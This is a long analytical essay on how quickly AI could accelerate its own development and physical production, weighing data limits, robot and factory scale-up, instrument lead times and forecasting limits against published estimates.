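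Developers now improve the quality of their data by collecting what skilled people already know, but this can only raise it to the level of the best experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce superior examples itself, by thinking for longer or setting itself harder problems. Davidson thinks this will work because a problem is often easier to set and check than to solve, but he expects it to be harder than copying experts. He also notes that data in many areas is already close to the best human standard. If progress in those areas has not slowed, this limit probably has only a small effect.

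He argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise go from human level to somewhat superhuman in 4 months, and from there to superintelligence in 1 month. If a lack of human data makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first. Multiplying the length of every step by the same number changes the speed of the explosion but not r.

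This result depends on the slowdown being equal at both steps. If the first step were slowed 1.5-fold and the second sixfold, both would take 6 months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson argues for an equal slowdown because AI lacks human examples in both steps, so their absence gives no reason to expect the second to be harder. This argument is reasonable for data that AI can generate and check on a computer. It is less convincing if later steps need new measurements, which may become slower and more expensive to obtain as the questions get harder. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

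One commenter on the essay thinks acceleration may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. The commenter argues that research taste goes out of date as a field moves, so a researcher must keep rebuilding it from a few recent examples. If so, the paradigm tax would apply again after every major discovery and could hold r below 1 until somebody solved sample efficiency. Davidson expects that people will at first keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce, but this would help only while they could keep up. A commenter on an Epoch AI post doubts a software-only explosion because developers will have spent tens of billions of dollars on practice environments by the time they automate AI research. Automated researchers would have to match that effort for whatever skills came next.

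### Learning every other job

After the explosion, AI would know a great deal about AI research and very little about most other work. Davidson thinks it could catch up quickly if it learned as efficiently as people. For each job, 1,000 people could wear cameras and record their screens for 4 months, which would provide about 330 years of experience.

However, those years of recordings would follow each person for at most four months. They would show a thousand engineers choosing materials for bridges, for instance, but not which bridges cracked a decade later. AI could learn some of these long-term outcomes from old records, where they exist. Where only one or two people have a skill, Davidson expects AI to learn it more slowly, by shadowing them as an apprentice would.

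Davidson explains why companies may also refuse to share their data, even when a deal would benefit everyone. In his example, suppliers of bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their know-how to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the third supplier takes $4 of that because nobody can replace it. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they made before. But if all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would have earned more by refusing. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and he thinks many companies would share their data if the AI trained on it worked only for them. He guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

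### Whether digital learning methods work on physical tasks

That timetable assumes that a learning method developed mostly on computers will also work in kitchens and factories. Davidson accepts that trained networks transfer badly to new tasks. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go. But the learning algorithm AlphaZero can master either game if it trains on that game, and the transformer, developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, yet people can use it to learn string theory. AI companies could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as a video game or a government IT system, add a few physical tasks, and repeat until the method transferred.

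These examples don't quite show that an ability to learn abstract tasks will transfer to the physical world. Chess and Go are both games that a computer can practise by itself. *Transformer* reports that self-driving cars took far longer than AlphaZero despite a similar approach, because safety limits how fast a car can learn on the road. Human learning evolved in the physical world and later proved useful for abstract work, which is transfer in the opposite direction. The transformer architecture does work on robots, but that alone doesn't show that it learns from as little practice as a person does.

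Recent experiments test parts of the claim. Disco103 is a learning rule that a computer discovered by training agents on 103 games (Gaspard 2026, *GREMLIN*). An earlier machine-discovered rule had carried over from simple grid worlds to Atari games. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, applied Disco103, which came from games with one learner, to tasks where two or more learn together. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 points, but an agent that had learned with the rule did slightly worse than before when paired with its untrained partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard method designed by people. In the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, against 3.0 for the human-designed method. The rule transferred, though unevenly, to problems unlike those it came from,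 all of which were simulations.

Older evidence comes from real machines. In *DayDreamer* (2022), roboticists let Dreamer, an algorithm that had done well in video games, learn directly on four robots without a simulator. It worked on all four with the same settings. But *Robotic World Model* (2025) describes two popular algorithms as impressive in simulation but impractical on real robots, because they need so many trials. Engineers often get round this by training in simulation first and then correcting the result with a little real data, as in *Simulation Distillation* (2026).

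*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the situation Davidson describes, because AI agents did the research. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) groups ENPIRE with other systems whose agents can rewrite a robot's training code as well as its rewards. Three coding agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, had to program a robot to push a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on a real robot because friction and the movement of objects varied between trials.

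Xiao and colleagues then encouraged the agents to combine a wider range of learning methods on later tasks. With up to eight attempts per trial, the system reached 99 per cent success on several real tasks, including putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. People had first helped the agents set up automatic resets and success checks. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to solve the block task from roughly five hours to two. The robots often stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, so faster agents would have shortened the work further.

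These results support a modest version of Davidson's claim. Digital methods can work on physical tasks, though AI may have to revise them after they fail on real equipment, which his plan allows for. None of the experiments shows that AI can learn an unfamiliar physical job with as little practice as a person, and his estimate of a year depends on AI being able to do so. If AI needs more practice than that, the third phase would take longer, but the second could still finish inside the data centre. AI might then be far better than people at AI research for years before it could run a chip factory, a gap much like the one Reed predicts.

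## The case that AI-run factories would shorten building times

An AI system that learned to run a chip factory could also help build the next one. If AI and robots could produce chips, buildings and power much faster than people do, today's lead times would apply only at the start.

### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describe three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. It could write better AI software. It could take over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML and design better chips. With robots, it could produce more chips by mining the raw materials and building and running the fabs. Each of these would improve AI, which could then do all three jobs better.

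The possible gains are measured in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. For example, an algorithm that does the same job with a tenth of the operations multiplies effective compute by ten.

| Feedback loop | Main delay in each round | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new methods into fabs and make a stock of new chips | About 10^6-fold |
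| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | About 10^5-fold, using solar power collected on Earth |

The gains are rough estimates from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The software estimate starts with the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought projected that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, making it 100,000 times less efficient than the brain. Better teaching material, and algorithms without the brain's biological constraints, might add a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10. But recent leading models have used only around 10^26 operations in training. If a model of that size could automate AI research, it would be only 100 times less efficient than the brain, and the total gain would be 1,000 times smaller.

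Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, while the minimum energy needed to erase a bit would allow about 3 × 10^19. Most of that gain would require a new kind of chip. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu find that CMOS chips, the kind used today, can become only 50 to 1,000 times more efficient.

For chip production, Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and could use 100 times that share, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold. AI's share has since grown. The AI data centres that existed at the end of 2025 had a capacity of 30 GW and would use nearly 1 per cent of the world's electricity if run at full capacity, so AI may already have used up a factor of three to ten of the 100-fold increase.

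The delay for chip technology is longer than the few weeks a fab needs to start printing a new design. Nvidia's AI chip revenue had been doubling about once a year, which suggests that making as many new chips as already exist would take about 12 months. Forethought adds that AI developers would struggle to get data on chip research, because specialists pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and don't work at AI companies. Chip production would be the last loop to start because it needs advanced robots.

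Forethought nevertheless considers chip production the loop most likely to keep accelerating. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, even without new ideas, and any improvement in the robots then makes each doubling faster than the last. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops, leaving out regulation and conflict. On these estimates, a software explosion could slow down, and AI progress could speed up again years later when new fabs opened.

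### The industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, physical production of all kinds, not only of chips, grows at an accelerating rate. Davidson and Hadshar divide it into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI does the planning and engineering and directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the factories and robots could together build a copy of themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. In the third, tiny machines build things with atomic precision. Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for weekly doubling.

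The most detailed evidence concerns the second stage. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow using the production methods of 2017. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel. He also uses tables that record how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out.

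From these, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together if the economy reinvested all its output. If that rate is *g* per year, then

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / *g*.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder estimates an annual growth rate *g* of 0.59 with factories running at emergency levels and 0.95 with every plant running nonstop, which give doubling times of about 14 months and 9 months. He assumes that robots cost $30,000 each, that mines need twice as much equipment as today, and that delays average six months for buildings and one month for machines. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and because extra factories would have no workers. If people still consumed a plausible share of output, Binder's doubling times would be 1.2 to 2.2 years.

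In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder shortens these times to between four and eight months without assuming any new technology. A robot economy would not need office blocks, and it could use cheap machines that wear out quickly and return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed many more workers than a modern one but used less equipment per ton, which would be worthwhile if labour cost almost nothing. These savings are less certain than the original estimate, partly because Binder took his limits on how flimsy each kind of equipment could be from an AI model's engineering guesses.

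The same work casts some doubt on the tenfold gain in the first stage. Binder notes that a factory at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 per cent more than an average one from the same inputs, and he attributes about a third of such differences to things AI could supply, such as good management. Bringing every factory up to the 90th percentile in those respects would add perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to output. Most of a tenfold increase would have to come from new technology, more equipment, or office workers moving into physical jobs.

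For the third stage, Forethought points out that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days, though it concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* gives a less exotic example, a solar power system with panels that last one year instead of 25. He calculates that it could produce enough energy to copy itself, and the factories that make it, in ten days to a month. This limit accounts only for energy, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips could take longer because their supply chains are longer and more complex.

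### From ten thousand robots to a billion

Suppose there are 10,000 capable robots and their number doubles at a steady rate. Reaching a billion means multiplying by 100,000, and

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6,

so it takes about 17 doublings. With a doubling time of one year, that is 17 years. With a doubling time of three months, it is a little over four.

Reaching about three million robots takes half of that time, so building the first few million quickly would shorten the total considerably. If car makers converted their plants and produced ten million robots, only 6.6 doublings would remain, or about 20 months at the faster rate.

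Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from roughly 10,000 humanoid robots a year at about $100,000 each, and thinks the cost could fall below $10,000 as production grows. He argues that manufacturers could reach a billion a year within five years by converting existing industry, especially car factories, because the quantity of material would be similar.

### How fast people could build robots

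*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, is a useful comparison because it assumes that ordinary engineers and workers do everything, with no robots building robots and no superintelligent AI directing the work.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
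| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the figure for humanoids, since most buyers want them for research or marketing and growth from a tiny base is easy. To estimate the effect of a surge in demand, they looked at wartime production. American fighter output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. Across the most comparable cases, yearly growth factors rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge would cut the doubling time to between 5 and 8 months for quadrupeds, and to between 10 and 16 months for established types of robot.

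Building new factories would cause the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Building a factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

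Parts would be the next constraint. Manufacturers already make seven billion cameras a year, far more than robots would need. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times as many as in 2025. More dexterous hands would need many more reducers. But making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip factory, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand output 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

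If that surge came at the end of 2027, then according to the study, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. To get from 10 million to Todd's billion in the two years left in his five-year forecast, output would have to double about every three and a half months. None of the wartime industries in the study grew that fast. Todd's forecast therefore depends on robots or AI speeding up the work, or on a far larger conversion of industry than in any of these cases.

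A commenter on Todd's article *Once robots can do physical jobs* expects production to reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter argues that bottlenecks can't be as tight as they look, because SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. This is good evidence that ordinary companies could move faster. But Denain and Rivière expect production of about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. To go from there to a billion a year in 12 months, production would have to double every month, and even the fastest new car factory takes longer than a month to build.

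### Slow first factories and scarce materials

Binder agrees that growth would start slowly, because today's economy produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, he simulates the change industry by industry, without letting people's consumption fall. He measures the economy's size by energy output because energy is the slowest essential part to expand. If the economy reinvests up to half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Under his faster assumptions, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. These times are counted from when AI can do all the work, so on these figures an industrial explosion would contribute little to a software take-off that lasted only a year.

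The simulation also starts with a planner who invests in the right industries at once. Real investors may hesitate to build far ahead of demand. Binder replies that a $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks, so it would attract a lot of investment. That holds for the first robots, but the price of their work would fall as robots became plentiful. Investors who foresaw this might build fewer factories. The wartime industries grew because governments wanted the output, and production fell sharply when that demand disappeared. But caution need not stop growth. In Binder's simulation, energy output would double within seven years even if people reinvested only 30 per cent of output and equipment took a year to come into use.

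Mining seems a more basic obstacle, since robots can't make ore. As miners use up rich deposits, they must dig up more rock for each ton of metal. Binder estimates that copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton if the economy grew tenfold. But mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, and manufacturers can replace much of the copper in wiring with aluminium. Oil is harder to replace. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double at today's costs.

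### Chips, specialists and permits

A commenter on Part 1 suggested that leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck, because doubling every year would mean an enormous expansion of a complex industry. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment a robot economy needs, and that building more fabs at once can compensate for long lead times, though he had not investigated the chip industry separately. Another commenter thought that older types of chip would be much easier to scale up than those that need ASML's most advanced machines.

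Binder's reply is more convincing about the economy than about AI capability, because robots might build houses and power stations very quickly with modest chips while AI developers still waited for the most advanced ones. He also assumes that AI can do a person's thinking with roughly as much computation as a brain. He concedes that growth could slow considerably if AI needed a thousand times as much, though he expects that gap to close quickly.

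Skilled labour is one shortage that AI might relieve. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a lack of skilled people will probably keep the total compute from new chips below 10^36 FLOP by 2034. AI could fill those jobs, but it would first have to learn the know-how that Reed thinks would take years to record.

Binder argues that if AI could do all but one task in 20, all the workers it replaced could move to the remaining task, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This works for tasks most people can learn, such as basic assembly, but even a large number of former office workers wouldn't help much with adjusting a lithography machine.

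Permits are a different kind of obstacle because governments can refuse them. Binder argues that a ban in one place would send factories elsewhere, and that countries would fear falling behind a rival whose industry doubled every year. The gap between Chinese and Western building times also suggests that much of the Western delay has nothing to do with concrete or steel. But Binder's argument identifies a motive for governments to allow robot factories and does not show that they will. Someone who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but offer very little evidence about how likely it is.

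### Which delays would remain

AI labour could most easily shorten delays where work is waiting for people. Robots could work through the night, and AI could prepare designs and permit applications in hours and coordinate thousands of suppliers. AI labour could also shorten queues for equipment. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder notes that a large power transformer takes about three months to make, although customers wait years for one. The rest of the wait is due to a backlog of orders. But clearing the backlog would require more transformer factories, so the first customers in an industrial explosion would still have to queue.

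Other steps take time no matter how many robots are available. Precast concrete needs about two weeks to cure, furnace linings also have to set, and a new fab needs many production runs before most of its chips work. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the fab being built up layer by layer. Binder assumes that AI could make most production processes three times as fast, which would cut this to a month, but nobody has demonstrated such a speedup for advanced chips.

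Such delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose factories could expand at a rate of *k* per year if new ones opened instantly, but each actually takes τ years to open. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *k* × e^(−*g*τ),

because the factories opening now came from the smaller economy of τ years ago. With *k* = 1 and a six-month delay, the doubling time rises from about 8 months to 12. With *k* = 4, it rises from 2 months to 5. Factories that are four times as productive therefore make the economy grow only about 2.4 times as fast. Halving the delay to three months would bring the doubling time down from 5 months to under 4.

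## How quickly new sensors and instruments can yield data

Scientific instruments also have lead times, some much longer than a chip factory's. A new measurement can take two days or more than 20 years, depending on the instrument. How quickly AI can observe more of the world therefore depends on which instruments it needs and how much it can learn without them.

### From approval to first data

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile, is one of the slow instruments, taking about 24 years to go from proposal to first public images. Astronomers proposed it in 2001, according to Wikiwand's *Vera C. Rubin Observatory*. Work on the mirror began in 2007 with private money, and official construction began in August 2014. A test camera recorded the first pixels in October 2024, and staff released the first public images in June 2025.

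The observatory still wasn't ready for its main job, a ten-year survey of the southern sky. After construction ended, staff spent months sharpening the images and making the observing more efficient (Rubin Observatory, 2025). A review board at the US National Science Foundation then had to approve the start (Helregel, 2026, *CAPS, NCSA Celebrate Beginning of LSST Project*). The survey began on 30 June 2026, twelve months after the first images. The observatory had earlier forecast a gap of four to seven months. Astronomers expect their first comprehensive results on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, in the 2028 or 2029 financial year, according to a Rubin Observatory talk (2026).

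The High-Luminosity LHC should take slightly longer than Rubin to get from approval to first data. It is an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. CERN expects it to raise the collider's luminosity, which determines how often protons collide, to as much as ten times the original design. A design study began in 2011, and CERN's council approved the project in 2016. By 2025 the project had committed more than 80 per cent of its budget of about $1.5 billion (Zerlauth, 2025), but installation had not begun.

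CERN switched off the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) on 29 June 2026. CERN's *Longer term LHC schedule* allows 42 months for installation and five more for final testing, with the first beam in June 2030. In 2019 CERN planned to start the upgraded machine at the end of 2027, according to LIP's *A new schedule for the LHC and its successor*. By 2022 it expected to finish commissioning in early 2029. In *Updated schedule for CERN’s accelerators*, Lamont later announced a further delay of about a year.

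Small satellites can yield data much sooner. Three former NASA scientists founded Planet Labs in 2010, and it launched its first test satellites, each about the size of a loaf of bread, in 2013. In February 2017 it put 88 satellites on a single rocket, and by the end of that year it was photographing almost all of Earth's land every day. Planet could improve its design between batches, which the builders of a single large telescope can't do. It could also build more satellites after an accident, as it did when a rocket exploded in 2014 with 26 of them on board.

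| Instrument | Design and approval | Manufacture and installation | Calibration and testing | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Observatory | 2001 to 2014 | 2014 to October 2024 | October 2024 to June 2026 | Ten years, with the first full data release after 12 to 14 months |
| High-Luminosity LHC | 2011 to 2016 | 2016 to January 2030 (planned) | January to June 2030 (planned) | About a decade |
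| Planet's satellites | 2010 to 2013 | 2013 to 2017, in batches | Batch by batch | Daily images since 2017 |

The stages overlap. Work on Rubin's mirror was under way seven years before official construction began, and CERN is testing magnets while it installs other equipment.

AI and robots could probably save the most time in manufacture and installation. Rubin took about 123 months from the start of construction to its first pixels, then another 20 months of testing before its survey began. If robots had built it three times as fast, the factor Binder assumes for most production processes, the total would have fallen from 143 months to 61. Building it ten times as fast would still have left a total of 32 months, because testing would have taken 20 of them.

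AI could also shorten some of the testing, for example by analysing trial images within minutes. But the telescope still has to photograph real stars on clear nights. To detect a change in the sky, its software also needs an earlier image of the same place, and the Rubin Observatory builds up these reference images region by region.

Robots could work through the night on CERN's equipment upgrade, which will occupy thousands of specialists for four years, but they would still need the parts. CERN originally planned to start removing old equipment in November 2025. CERN's *Long Shutdown 3 schedule and readiness review* called the start of removal "a step of no return" and warned that not all the new equipment would be ready by then. Engineers are also testing a 95-metre replica of the new magnet system at −271.3 °C, according to CERN's *HiLumi LHC* (2026). Faster factories could deliver parts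 sooner, but someone would still have to cool and test the magnets.

The 13 years between Rubin's proposal and its construction are harder to interpret. Better engineering tools might have shortened this period, but the project also had to compete with other telescopes for priority and raise money. A government that badly wanted an instrument could skip much of that competition and fundraising.

Many questions don't require a new instrument design. A laboratory that already owns a large DNA sequencer can complete a run in about two days, and manufacturers make billions of cameras a year. According to Laser Focus World, the Rubin Observatory's camera has 3,200 megapixels and an iPhone 17 Pro's has 48, so 67 phones have as many pixels as Rubin's camera. The phones couldn't replace it, because they would miss the faint objects that Rubin can detect with its 8.4-metre mirror. Mass production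 has made pixels cheap, but nobody mass-produces mirrors of that size.

Telescopes and colliders are also poor guides to how fast AI itself can improve. They limit how quickly AI could learn certain things about the universe, but better training algorithms don't require better measurements of dark energy. AI's own growth depends more on measurements of chips, materials and factories, and most of the instruments that take those are far smaller than telescopes or colliders.

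### How much more sensors help

As with the coin flips, many cheap sensors can often replace a long wait, because random errors partly cancel when people average the readings. If a single reading is typically off by σ, the average of *N* independent readings is typically off by

σ / √*N*.

Making an average ten times as precise takes 100 times as many independent readings. If a thermometer is typically off by 1 °C, the average of 100 such readings is off by about 0.1 °C. One thermometer that gives an independent reading every minute would take 100 minutes to produce them, but 100 thermometers would take one minute. Reducing the error to 0.01 °C would take 10,000 readings, or nearly a week with one thermometer.

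Averaging readings from many sensors doesn't remove an error they all share. If the factory set every thermometer half a degree too high, the average will also be half a degree too high, no matter how many thermometers people use. Somebody has to compare them with a more accurate instrument, which is one purpose of calibration.

Extra sensors also can't speed up a slow process. About 85 tropical storms form around the world each year. More satellites could measure each storm in finer detail, but meteorologists would still have to wait almost 60 years to observe another 5,000 storms. Similarly, engineers could test 100 batteries side by side to estimate more precisely how long they last, but if the batteries last ten years, the test takes ten years. To get an answer sooner, the engineers would need an early sign of wear that predicts when a battery will fail.

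Particle physicists can get round this problem by producing more collisions, though waiting doesn't make any single collision more informative. The upgraded collider should eventually provide about ten times as much data as CERN originally planned for the LHC. By the formula above, that reduces random error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. CERN is stopping its main machine for four years to carry out the upgrade.

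### Forecasts in a chaotic system

Better measurements bring even smaller returns in a chaotic system, where small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the measurements of today's weather contain an error *e*, the forecast for *t* days ahead contains an error of

*e* × 2^(*t*/2).

The forecast becomes useless when its error reaches some larger amount *E*, which happens after

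2 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Making today's measurements ten times as accurate extends a forecast by 2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 days, and making them 100 times as accurate extends it by 13.3 days. If forecasters do this by averaging more readings, they need 100 times as many for 6.6 days and 10,000 times as many for 13.3. The same kind of error growth underlies Amodei's point that chaos limits how far extra computing power can improve a forecast.

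The real atmosphere gives less than this, because errors don't all grow at the same rate. Errors about the position of a large weather system may take days to double, but errors about individual storm clouds can double within hours and then spread to larger systems. As instruments improve, the errors that remain are increasingly the small, fast-growing ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could set a fixed limit on forecasting. Suppose, for instance, that each tenfold improvement adds only half as many days as the one before. The total gain is then

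6.6 + 3.3 + 1.7 + … ≈ 13.3 days,

however good the instruments become. Forecasting models also add errors of their own. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that longer forecasts can require exponentially more measurements, but points out that people may still be far from the limit of how far ahead they can predict. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events, such as whether Russian forces would enter a certain Ukrainian city. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

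Superforecasters had no special instruments, and most had no expertise in the subjects of the questions. Sotala doubts that they considered far more factors than other people. A newspaper columnist reported that they did about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data, though the American intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied this. If the report is right, better thinking helped more in that contest than better data.

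This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters miss a lot, but weaker evidence about how far ahead a superintelligence could predict. Sotala also cites a finding that forecasts of political events fall towards chance when the events are three to five years away. Superforecasters got closer to that limit than other people, but nobody has shown that more intelligence could extend it very far.

Sotala also disputes the idea that AI must learn slowly because it has to interact with the world. Chess players improve by studying old grandmaster games, guessing each move and then checking what the grandmaster played. An AI system could similarly test its predictions about people against the huge number of conversations already online. He concedes that physics would probably need new experiments, but thinks AI might gain enough ability from easier subjects without them.

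A record of a conversation or a factory contains only what somebody chose to write down or film, unlike a chess record, which contains every move, so a student can check any guess about what the players did.

### What software has found in existing measurements

AlphaFold learned from protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, where laboratories had been depositing them since 1971. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy writes that working out one structure could take a doctoral student's entire thesis, and guesses that the data took about 100,000 PhD-years to produce. He also reports a claim by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that AlphaFold then did a billion PhD-years of work in one year.

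If we take both figures at face value, each year of laboratory work led to another 10,000 years' worth of predicted structures. They are very rough, though, and a prediction is worth less than a measurement. Duraisamy adds that AlphaFold solved only the problem of predicting a protein's static shape from its sequence. Still, its example suggests that AI could make very fast progress wherever people have already built a large, reliable archive of data. In a field without one, AI might have to start by collecting measurements, as the protein laboratories did.

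Weather forecasting is another field with a good archive. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that predicts hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the pace of the past 20 years, that improvement would have taken about a decade.

The number of bytes is a bad measure of how long data takes to gather. DeepMind trained the model on almost 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Rubin's camera, at about ten terabytes a night, would produce as many bytes in about two nights. But Duraisamy notes that AI weather models rely on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on ways to combine readings from many sensors.

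The chaotic system above gives a rough idea of the gain's size. If errors double every two days, forecasting one day further requires starting errors that are smaller by a factor of √2. Forecasters would need twice as many readings to achieve that by averaging, so in this simplified system the better software had the same effect as doubling the number of sensors.

The model also uses surprisingly coarse data, on a grid of squares 28 kilometres across. Forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail near its centre. A smaller version did well with squares 111 kilometres across. DeepMind's researchers don't fully understand why such coarse data is enough. Apparently it contained more information about storms than most meteorologists realised, which is the sort of thing Yudkowsky expects a better reasoner to discover. However, each forecast still has to start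 from fresh measurements of the atmosphere, and nobody knows whether the same archive could extend forecasts by another day.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that its AI agents had made by searching existing DNA databases. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. The pattern appears to belong to an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The search used about 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as a full-time employee works in ten years, though an agent's hour and a person's are not really comparable.

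As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. To find out, biologists would probably have to make them, put them into cells and see what happened. The databases were enough to show that the system existed, but neither the agents nor the biologists could work out its function from them. A better reasoner might infer the function from the sequence, or at least suggest which experiment to try first.

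There is also a dispute over who made the discovery, covered in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

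If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is weaker evidence that AI can do science alone, but it is still good evidence that DNA databases contain things nobody has published. Both the human team and the agents found the pattern without a new kind of instrument.

Existing databases can be hard for AI to use. In a case study that Anthropic published, researchers asked several AI agents to fetch genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent, without any new measurements, when the researchers gave the agents a program that retrieves records by fixed rules.

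### Automated laboratories

When archived data runs out, researchers have to run experiments to get more. AI can already speed up much of the work before and after an experiment. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed working protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Designing a binder from scratch has traditionally taken months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. Claude worked in 48-hour sessions, each of which could use up to 12,500 hours of H100 time, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout.

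Laboratories then had to make the proteins and test them. Adaptyv Bio, which did the testing, concluded that Claude was at least as good as an expert at operating protein design software, but cautioned that AI could not yet solve all diseases. A binder that attaches to its target in a test still has to work in a patient, and the 48-hour design session does not shorten the clinical trial.

Claude also took only 23 and 19 minutes to interpret two datasets when researchers gave it raw instrument files from a contract laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. It put the purity of a compound at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33 per cent.

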